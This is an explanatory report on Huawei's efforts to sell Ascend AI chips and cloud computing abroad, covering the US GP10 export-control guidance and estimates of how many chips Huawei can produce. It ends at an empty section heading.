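# Huawei's plans to export Ascend AI chips

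## What Huawei has offered abroad and how buyers have responded

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, also designs AI chips under the name Ascend. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train a big model, then need more of them for inference, which means using the finished model to answer users' requests.

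The Ascend 910B is the oldest chip Huawei offered abroad in 2025 and 2026. The 910C combines two such processors in one package and was the company's best product in 2025. The 950 family followed in 2026, in two versions. According to the planned specifications in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, both versions perform a quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, but the 950DT has faster memory and suits training and generating answers, while the 950PR suits recommendation systems and processing prompts.

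The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 on national security grounds, after US prosecutors accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled items to anyone on that list. Later US rules cut Huawei off from the leading foreign chip factories and from much of the equipment it would need to match them.

The American company Nvidia dominates the market outside China. By mid-2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia alone had made deals to receive well over a million chips over several years from Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD, according to a Bloomberg News report republished by Advisor Perspectives. US officials and Huawei itself say Ascend chips are a generation or more behind Nvidia's.

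Huawei can reach a foreign customer by selling chips or whole servers, by giving remote access to machines in China, or by renting out capacity through its cloud division, Huawei Cloud. A customer that buys the hardware can install it at home and keep its data there, but Huawei permanently gives up those chips at a time when it says it cannot meet demand in China. With remote access, Huawei keeps the machines and can use them to serve Chinese customers again once the foreign one leaves. However, the customer's data has to go to China, which probably rules out remote access for most sensitive government work. A foreign company that rents Ascend capacity through Huawei Cloud may be using a chip in China or one in its own country, because Huawei Cloud runs data centres in China and abroad.

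### The 2025 offers

The first public sign of an Ascend export came in May 2025, when a Malaysian official announced a deployment of Ascend chips in Malaysia and then withdrew the statement. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was pursuing a deal there for about 3,000 chips. Huawei said it had not shipped any Ascend chips to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from the project, which was private. By July the project's status was unclear. Also in May, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break US export rules.

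Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about buying the 910B, citing about half a dozen people who asked for anonymity. Huawei declined to comment. The volumes on offer were "in the low thousands" of chips, a figure some outlets misread as a price. According to the report, Huawei was not prepared to export the 910C because supplies were short and it wanted them for Chinese firms that cannot get the best American chips. Foreign customers could use the 910C only through remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 of them.

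None of this had produced a finalised deal. In the UAE, the parties involved, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed no interest. The state of the talks in Thailand was unclear. Saudi Arabia seemed the most open of the three. A single anonymous source described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a state body, as advanced, but the authority declined to comment. The Saudis also had a reason to hold back, because a state-backed Saudi AI fund had said it would divest from China if the US asked. No Saudi purchase has since been confirmed. A year later, Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), a Portuguese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, described more than a year of failed attempts to sell to customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

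Huawei's pitch struggled because it offered only a few thousand older chips, while the Gulf states expected a million or more from American firms. American delays may have kept Huawei under consideration. In July 2025, the Commerce Department had still not approved chip shipments for billions of dollars' worth of the deals that President Trump had promoted in the Gulf that May.

US officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's small offers. Some wanted to approve the American sales quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers who would buy more later. Others argued that a company offering a few thousand chips, and not its best ones, posed no urgent threat, so the US could take its time and insist on stricter security conditions at foreign data centres. Events in Egypt a year later suggest that the argument for moving quickly had gained support.

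The hardware behind CloudMatrix 384 has found many customers, but apparently in China. Huawei said in July 2026 that more than 750 of its 384-chip systems were in commercial use, as Li reported in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Li lists internet companies, telecoms operators, banks, schools and hospitals among the users, and mentions no foreign customer.

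### Newer chips and government buyers in 2026

In 2026 Huawei began to talk about the 950 abroad, at first cautiously. Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, confirmed in June that the company was studying whether to run the new chips in its cloud and AI services in the region (Patrick, 2026, in the South China Morning Post's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He would not give a timeline and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, where Huawei had launched the 950PR in March and buyers included Alibaba and ByteDance. Under this plan, Huawei would own the Ascend hardware in Latin America and rent it out rather than sell it.

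In November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026), on a small Chilean technology site, made a more definite claim, naming Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as the places for new Huawei data-centre investments with the 950DT. This claim deserves less weight than Chen's interview, in which a named executive spoke of a study rather than a decision.

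The evidence for a South Korean order is weaker still. In the July article, Li passed on market talk that South Korean cloud providers had secured a first order of 2,000 Ascend 950 chips and that Huawei was also working on deals in Russia and Malaysia, but added that there was no official confirmation. The South Korean order would be a surprising success for Huawei because the country is a US ally with ready access to Nvidia's products.

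The offer to Egypt is much better documented, because Bloomberg cited documents from the bid. In August 2026 it emerged that Huawei had proposed to build AI data centres with 2,008 Ascend chips for the Egyptian government. *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, adds that Huawei was answering a tender from Cairo and that the centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses. Those uses help to explain why Huawei offered hardware, since a government is unlikely to send military or surveillance data to a cluster in China.

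Of the 2,008 chips, 1,408 were 950DTs for a cloud on which Egypt could train models. Huawei builds its 950 systems in cabinets of 64, so these chips would fill exactly 22 cabinets. The other 600 would go into two inference clusters. Pixel Magazine describes those 600 as a mixture of the 950DT and the older 910B, while Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, says Huawei proposed one or the other. Both say construction would take twelve months.

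This installation is small, equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's top processors according to Pixel Magazine. It matters because it would be a first, though the two accounts differ on what kind. Adeli calls it the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips, if Huawei completes it. Pixel Magazine makes the broader claim that it is the first confirmed export of any Ascend chips for AI data centres outside China. If that is right, none of the 910B offers of 2025 had led to a confirmed delivery.

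The US State Department responded by assembling a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). That is a lot of diplomatic effort for a contract of this size. It gives other governments a reason to invite Huawei to bid even if they don't want its chips, because a bid from Huawei may lead to a better American offer.

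President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, his first visit to Egypt in a decade, and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology. The visit does not seem to have secured the contract, and there is no confirmed Huawei contract in Egypt. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) judged that the Americans had come out ahead. Lee was writing for Alhurra, a broadcaster founded by the US government, so this judgement warrants some caution.

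On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme in "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure that gives a country more control over its own data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The government was evaluating the 910C. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that no foreign government had previously openly chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones, that the number of chips was unclear, and that nobody had signed anything as of 8 September.

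Although the plan was unsigned, it differed considerably from the Malaysian episode of 2025 because the prospective buyer was a government. The Malaysian project was private, and the government there kept away from it. Huawei's position had also changed. In July 2025 it would not export the 910C, but fourteen months later the chip was a candidate to be the main processor in a foreign state project.

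It is less clear why Malaysia would get the 910C while Egypt was to get the 950DT. Stan describes the 950 line as still in limited production, which would make the older 910C easier to supply. Pixel Magazine reports nearly the opposite, that Huawei can now secure supplies of the 950DT after barely managing to produce the 910C. Perhaps each government asked for something different.

Huawei is also bringing complete 950 systems to Europe. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes a machine with up to 8,192 chips, housed in 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets that cover about 1,000 square metres. A full-size system would have four times as many chips as the whole Egyptian bid. No European order on that scale is known, and the reported quantities that Huawei has discussed with foreign buyers have been around 2,000 or 3,000 chips.

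### Selling computing power without selling chips

Chinese companies have meanwhile begun to sell foreigners the output of AI chips that never leave China, a trade known as token export. A token is a small unit of data that a model reads or writes, and providers commonly charge by the token. People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026), a China Daily feature from June, gives the example of a designer in Southeast Asia who asks an AI tool to sharpen a product photo and remove the background. Servers in China do the work, and the sale counts as a Chinese export although nothing has gone through a port. The feature comes from state media and is promotional, but the business it describes has attracted investment.

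In mid-November 2026, an AI cluster built to serve foreign users began operating in Shantou, a coastal city in southern China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the cost at 1 billion yuan ($150 million). Huawei set up the project with several other Chinese companies, and Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates it. The cluster uses Ascend 950DT chips and is next to a landing station for state-owned China Telecom's undersea cables, presumably to shorten the route to users abroad. They send requests through the cables and receive only the results.

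Huawei Cloud's newest service lets customers train their own models on a computing cluster, as well as buy answers from a model. Huawei says Huawei Cloud released a product called AI Cluster Service at one of its own events. In September, Huawei Cloud head Zhou Yuefeng announced that an Ascend 950 cluster service would open in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November (Wallstreetcn, *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用*, 2026; TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026).

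The system behind the service joins 1,024 chips through UnifiedBus, Huawei's own interconnect, so they can address 256 terabytes of memory as a single pool. TechNode gives its peak speed as one exaflop, or a quintillion operations a second, on eight-bit numbers, and twice that on four-bit numbers. This equals the planned speed of one chip multiplied by 1,024, so it is a theoretical maximum, not a measurement of useful work. Huawei also says that large models can train on the system from start to finish without extra cluster-level adaptation. That would matter at least as much as speed to a foreign developer used to Nvidia's products, but only customers' experience can test the claim.

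The overseas launch went ahead on schedule. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the service became commercially available outside China on 30 November. Huawei says the platform can sustain a training run for 40 days and resume within 10 minutes of a failure, and that it processes 20% more tokens than the previous generation. Fast recovery matters because in a cluster of a thousand chips, some part is likely to fail during a long run, and every stoppage leaves the other chips idle.

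TechNode names no foreign customer and gives no location for the machines. If they are in China, Huawei has widened the offer it made with CloudMatrix 384 in 2025 by using a newer chip and opening the service to customers generally. If they are in data centres abroad, Huawei's most advanced chips have already left China without being sold, and Egypt would not be the first country to receive them. The limited evidence suggests that they are in China. In June, Chen was still studying whether to run the 950 in Latin America, and the cluster that opened for foreign users two weeks before the launch is in Shantou. But Huawei had more than five months after Chen's interview to change its plans, and it may well serve different regions from different places.

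## How US export rules reach a Huawei chip used abroad

Any customer for these offers has to consider US law, even one that buys a Chinese chip from a Chinese company and never deals with an American. The reason is *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued on 13 May 2025. BIS reasoned that someone had probably broken US rules in making Huawei's AI chips, and that anyone who knows this and uses one of the chips breaks the rules too.

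### How a violation follows the chip

BIS first has to show that US law applies to a chip from a Chinese factory. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, through provisions called foreign direct product rules. The rule for AI chips applies to a control category, 3A090, that BIS defines by performance. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a 3A090 chip can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if the factory relies on an essential piece of equipment that is itself such a product. A single machine can be enough, even if it tests chips rather than makes them.

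BIS thinks Chinese chips in this category probably meet one or both of these conditions. That is plausible, since American companies dominate chip-design software and have supplied many of the machines in Chinese chip factories. Analysts have also found foreign-made parts in the 910C, which makes a violation more plausible for that model.

Many transactions in goods subject to the EAR need no licence, so a chip is not illegal just because the EAR covers it. But BIS pointed to transfers during production that probably did need a US licence, even if they took place entirely within China. The designer sends its design files to the factory, and the factory later sends the finished chip back to the designer or on to another seller. BIS gave the involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, as a further reason to require a licence. If nobody obtained the required licences,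 a violation occurred before the chip reached a foreign customer.

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) extends the consequences to that customer. It bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it (BIS, *General Prohibitions*). Some other rules have standing exemptions, called licence exceptions, that spare exporters an application, but GP10 has none. Peter Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that a related provision also forbids negotiations to facilitate such dealings. If he is right, a buyer could be at risk before it signs anything.

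BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes are subject to GP10, and extended the warning to boards and servers. It threatened penalties including imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges may be the most serious penalty for a foreign company with few staff or assets in the US, because it could stop other companies from supplying the company with goods subject to US export controls.

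BIS told anyone planning to deal in such a chip to confirm with the supplier first that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the transfer of the chip out of it. A customer would therefore be asking Huawei to show US licences that it is very unlikely to have. BIS promised not to act against people who obtain a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to learn what an individual chip can do. This exemption would let a laboratory take a 910C apart, but it probably would not cover a ministry testing a few hundred in a pilot data centre.

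### What a buyer has to know

GP10 depends on knowledge, and a foreign buyer will usually not know which software Huawei's engineers used or which machines were in the factory. But knowledge under the EAR includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something exists or will happen, and BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. According to an article on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the standard is aimed at wilful blindness. US foreign bribery law has had the same standard since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that pay bribes through agents.

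The guidance helps create the knowledge that GP10 requires, because a buyer can less easily plead ignorance once BIS has publicly announced a high probability of violations. Lichtenbaum traces this method to the war in Ukraine. Before 2022, BIS typically applied GP10 after a company had reported its own illegal export and needed permission to deal with the goods again. After the Russian invasion, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of new controls. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft then had notice of the apparent violation, and BIS declared that the aircraft were "effectively grounded" for international flights from Russia.

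The method may work less well for chips. BIS could identify each aircraft by an observable flight, but it has to infer what happened between Huawei and its factories. An airliner also needs fuel and maintenance wherever it lands, often from companies that want to stay on good terms with the US, whereas Huawei can maintain its own chips.

It is also debatable how much a warning proves about someone who never read it. GW Thompson Law raised that doubt about a different export case, in which the exporter may not have read an outsider's tip-off. But after the publicity, it would be hard to believe that a government or large company negotiating over thousands of Ascend chips was unaware of the warning.

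### Chips missing from the list

BIS's list does not include the 950, the newest chip that Huawei offers abroad. But BIS called the list illustrative and applied the same reasoning to any 3A090 chip from a company headquartered in China. That reasoning covers the 950 if the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The 950's planned speed of about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of about 8,000 (1,000 × 8). Its doubled speed on four-bit numbers gives the same result (2,000 × 4). The threshold is 4,800. BIS set it in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which tightened the original limits after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just outside them. To fall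 below this threshold, the 950 would have to run at less than 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second, at least 40% slower than planned.

BIS rewrote parts of its chip rules in November 2026, but the summary of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions no new threshold. The law firm also notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The 950 therefore appears to be covered. BIS said it would update its list as needed, but there is no sign of a version that adds the 950. A buyer of the 950, unlike a buyer of the 910C, could point out that BIS never named the chip. That is a weak excuse, since Huawei advertises the chip's speed and the calculation takes a few seconds.

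### Softer words in Washington and a threat from Beijing

BIS's first press release was more strongly worded than its guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported on 13 May that, according to the Commerce Department, using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. BIS soon removed those words from the release, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* recounts, but it left the guidance in place. In the guidance, BIS wrote that using the chips "risks violating" the controls, which fits an argument based on probabilities. The edit did not exempt foreign users, because BIS still addressed the guidance to people and companies in the US and abroad.

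Law firms have described the force of the guidance differently. CM Trade Law, a blog by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, said it in effect prohibits both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing the named chips. Freshfields called it notice of a risk and wrote that unauthorised dealings "may potentially violate" the EAR. Freshfields' description is closer to the text, although a cautious company would probably behave the same way under either.

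In meetings with industry groups, BIS officials went further than the document. According to Lichtenbaum, they said they would regard most activities connected with such a chip as raising a GP10 issue. These include supplying any item that someone else will build into an Ascend server, and updating software on a computer with Ascend chips if the software supports the use of the chips. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because only the chip is tied to a violation, and a company that sells a part for the server is arguably not using or servicing the chip. He urged BIS to put its interpretation and reasoning in an official document.

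On 21 May 2025 a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded that anyone who implements the US measures, or helps to, may be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law and "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities". According to Export Compliance Daily, this law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China.

A company that does business in both the US and China may now face trouble whether it accepts or refuses Ascend chips. Suppose a Singaporean data-centre operator with a branch in Shanghai is offered some. If it installs them, it risks US penalties. If it refuses and cites the guidance, Chinese officials could treat the refusal as helping to implement the US measure. Its safest course is probably to refuse on grounds of price, software or delivery dates, without mentioning the guidance. Such refusals would make the guidance's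 effect hard to measure, because some of the buyers it deterred would give other reasons.

Companies caught between the two governments have since had more to worry about. On 1 December 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reported on a US advisory about Chinese measures that put American firms at risk, covering matters from chip intellectual property to exit bans.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

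Huawei Cloud's overseas launch of its Ascend 950 service raises the question of whether renting time on a chip counts as the "use" that GP10 forbids. In ordinary English, someone who trains a model on a rented chip is using that chip. But BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer of Huawei Cloud might therefore argue that it buys a service and that only Huawei uses the chip.

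Those opinions probably do not protect the customer. They concern a provider that offers computing capacity to others, whereas GP10 also covers acts that involve no export, such as storing or using an item. The officials' view of software updates supports the same conclusion. If updating a program that supports an Ascend chip counts as servicing the chip, then running a training job on the chip for several weeks seems very likely to count as using it. BIS does not appear to have ruled on this question.

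Even if renting a chip counts as using it, a customer violates GP10 only if it acts with knowledge. A company that rents a cluster sold under the Ascend name knows which chips it is getting. But a Southeast Asian designer who pays a Chinese AI service to retouch a photo may not know whether Nvidia or Huawei made the processors, and may have little reason to ask. GP10 is therefore probably less able to deter token exports than any other part of Huawei's foreign business.

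In November 2026, BIS tightened its approach to cloud computing, mainly to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips abroad. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to firms with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which 1,500 Ascend 950s would reach. If BIS is right that the EAR cover Ascend chips, the requirement would in principle also apply to a large Ascend data centre outside China that served Chinese companies.

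### What BIS could do to a buyer

BIS does not seem to have punished anyone for using an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum, writing three months after the guidance, cited no such case, and none has appeared in the coverage of Huawei's later bids abroad.

A contested case would expose some weaknesses in BIS's position. The guidance is BIS's interpretation of a much older prohibition, and a court might not accept it. BIS would also have to establish a violation involving a particular customer's chips, rather than rely on the high probability of violations in Chinese chip-making generally, and most of the evidence is in China. Lichtenbaum thinks a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised production. This would in effect require the buyer to prove its innocence, and it is unknown whether that would survive a challenge. BIS's jurisdiction depends on the use of American design software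 and machines, so its argument will weaken for future chips if Chinese firms replace them.

BIS would find it harder to punish a foreign government than a company. But a government that builds a data centre needs contractors, lenders, and suppliers of networking equipment and software, and many of these depend on American goods or customers. Lichtenbaum advises US firms to consider finding out whether their customers have Chinese AI chips and asking those customers to confirm that they comply with the EAR. An Ascend buyer could therefore lose suppliers even if BIS never opens a case.

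How much the US rules matter to a buyer depends on what it gets from the US. A Gulf company waiting for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to avoid a dispute over 3,000 Ascends, whereas a Russian company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips has very little to lose.

Malaysia, whose sovereign AI programme may become the first test of the Huawei chip rule against a government, risks losing access to Nvidia chips. In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies that meet reporting conditions. BIS cited the risk of diversion and did not present the requirement as a response to Huawei's sales. But a Malaysian state project that wants Nvidia chips now needs US approval, which officials could delay or refuse without proving anything about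 how Huawei made the 910C. By BIS's reasoning, a shipment of Ascend chips to Malaysia would also need a licence.

BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It is not clear whether BIS would count a government's own purchase of Ascend chips as evasion.

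## How many chips Huawei can make and how many it can spare

Even a buyer that accepts the legal risk may struggle to get the chips, because Huawei says it cannot make enough of them even for China. In the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that the company produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures for the same years are 4.5 million and 5.9 million.

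### From silicon wafer to finished chip

To make an Ascend chip, a factory prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Huawei designs the dies and other companies make them. Many of the dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's processors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

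Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest circuits in several passes on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

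Defects reduce SMIC's output further. The share of dies that work falls exponentially with area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, and about 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). These figures aren't measurements of SMIC's factories, but they suggest why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, since the same wafers would yield about twice as much working silicon.

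Ascend chips also compete with Huawei's phones for advanced production capacity. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (金角财经, 2026) recounts a press event in late September 2026 where a journalist asked Huawei executive Richard Yu how the company divides its supply. Yu replied that China's capacity still could not meet fast-growing demand, though it was broadly enough for current phone shipments.

The processor then needs memory. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate the market. The US restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks in the preceding months. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller one, XMC, are only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

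In the last step, a packaging company mounts the dies and memory on a shared base called an interposer. A failure here can waste good dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's recent packages worked. Packaging is a relative strength of Chinese industry, but it gets harder as Huawei puts more silicon into each package.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI thinks memory runs out first, so it estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and converts that into chips. The last two columns of this table follow from its figures.

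| Chip | Units in 2026 | Main source of memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 | 40,000 |

For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with 13 million 16-gigabyte memory stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts the memory for the roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because some of the 2025 chips probably used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

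The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls them "highly speculative". It took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China, treated it as smuggling income, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte.

The figure for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 30,000 during 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will not reach 30,000 until the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. These two assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs carry 96 gigabytes of memory rather than the 144 that Huawei has advertised. With 144 gigabytes each, the same memory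 would be enough for about 210,000 chips instead of 320,000.

Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans, not from a calculation based on memory supply. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation if both figures come from Huawei's plans.

Statements by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggest that 1.5 million may be too high. At a press roundtable on 17 September 2026, he said the supply of the 950PR was "not very big" and large systems with the 950DT were still in testing. Huawei would supply these systems at scale from the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the company's summary in Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Huawei could still make 320,000 950DTs in 2026,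 but many would reach customers in 2027.

### A chip designed around the memory shortage

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and processor, half as much as the older 910C and 40% as much as the 950DT.

The effect on users depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. It can read many tokens of a prompt at once, so the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It writes an answer one token at a time and has to read through its stored data again for each one. If a chip had to read 80 gigabytes for every step, the 950PR could manage at most 20 steps a second and the 950DT at most 50. Huawei therefore reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

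Epoch AI infers that the 950PR does not use HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory appears to sit too far from the processor for HBM, and CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory, when production began. Huawei describes the memory in both chips as its own forms of HBM and has not said who makes it, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

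Prices support the view that fast memory is the main bottleneck. Unnamed sources told Reuters in September that a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan and that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card. The two cards use the same processor dies, so most of the price difference probably comes from memory.

But HBM cannot be the only limit. If the 950PR needs no HBM, a shortage of it doesn't explain why Huawei isn't making many more of these chips, even though customers are paying a third more for them than in January. SMIC's capacity, packaging or the supply of the memory the 950PR uses instead must also be limiting production. Yu's remarks point to SMIC. Epoch AI acknowledges that its projections of output from Chinese memory are upper limits if dies or packaging run short before HBM does.

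### What the chips add up to

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because one Nvidia chip can do the work of several Ascends. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that went on sale in 2022 and performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

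By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. A third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory, and these account for more than 40% of its computing power.

Epoch AI counts the 910C as about 0.8 of an H100, more than the newer 950. The 910C cannot process eight-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares its speed with the H100's on 16-bit numbers instead. A government buying the 910C would not necessarily get less computing power per chip than one buying the 950DT, at least for 16-bit work. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI thinks the real gap between Nvidia and Huawei is probably wider than these figures show, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

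### Why US officials gave a much lower figure

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend production capacity that year would be "at or below 200,000" chips. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a repost of a Reuters story. *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up. He also warned them against "a false sense of security".

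Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is at least four times the official figure. Kessler did not explain that figure in the published remarks, so the reasons for the gap are partly guesswork. Most likely, officials estimated only what Chinese factories could make, which left out the TSMC dies that Huawei had already stockpiled. Epoch AI counts every finished chip, wherever its parts came from. Kessler was also forecasting in the middle of the year, before anyone could know how quickly Huawei would use up its stockpiles.

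Different definitions of a chip do not explain the gap. Epoch AI counts each two-die 910C as one chip, so counting dies instead would make its figure even higher.

A week before the hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given a similar number, but TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes it as China's total output of advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones. That cannot be right if it includes phone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. The official figure may have been a rough estimate whose meaning changed as officials repeated it.

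Other analysts put Epoch AI's figure at the high end. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed 800,000 chips in 2025 to show that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even with that many. It called the assumption "very aggressive" and said it was double the highest public estimates.

Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei had delivered more than a thousand of its 384-chip systems (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). That makes at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any in smaller servers. This total fits Epoch AI's estimate more easily than Kessler's figure for 2025. Kessler's figure could still be correct, since Huawei may have delivered many of the chips in 2026, but only if production rose very quickly that year.

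### What is left for foreign customers

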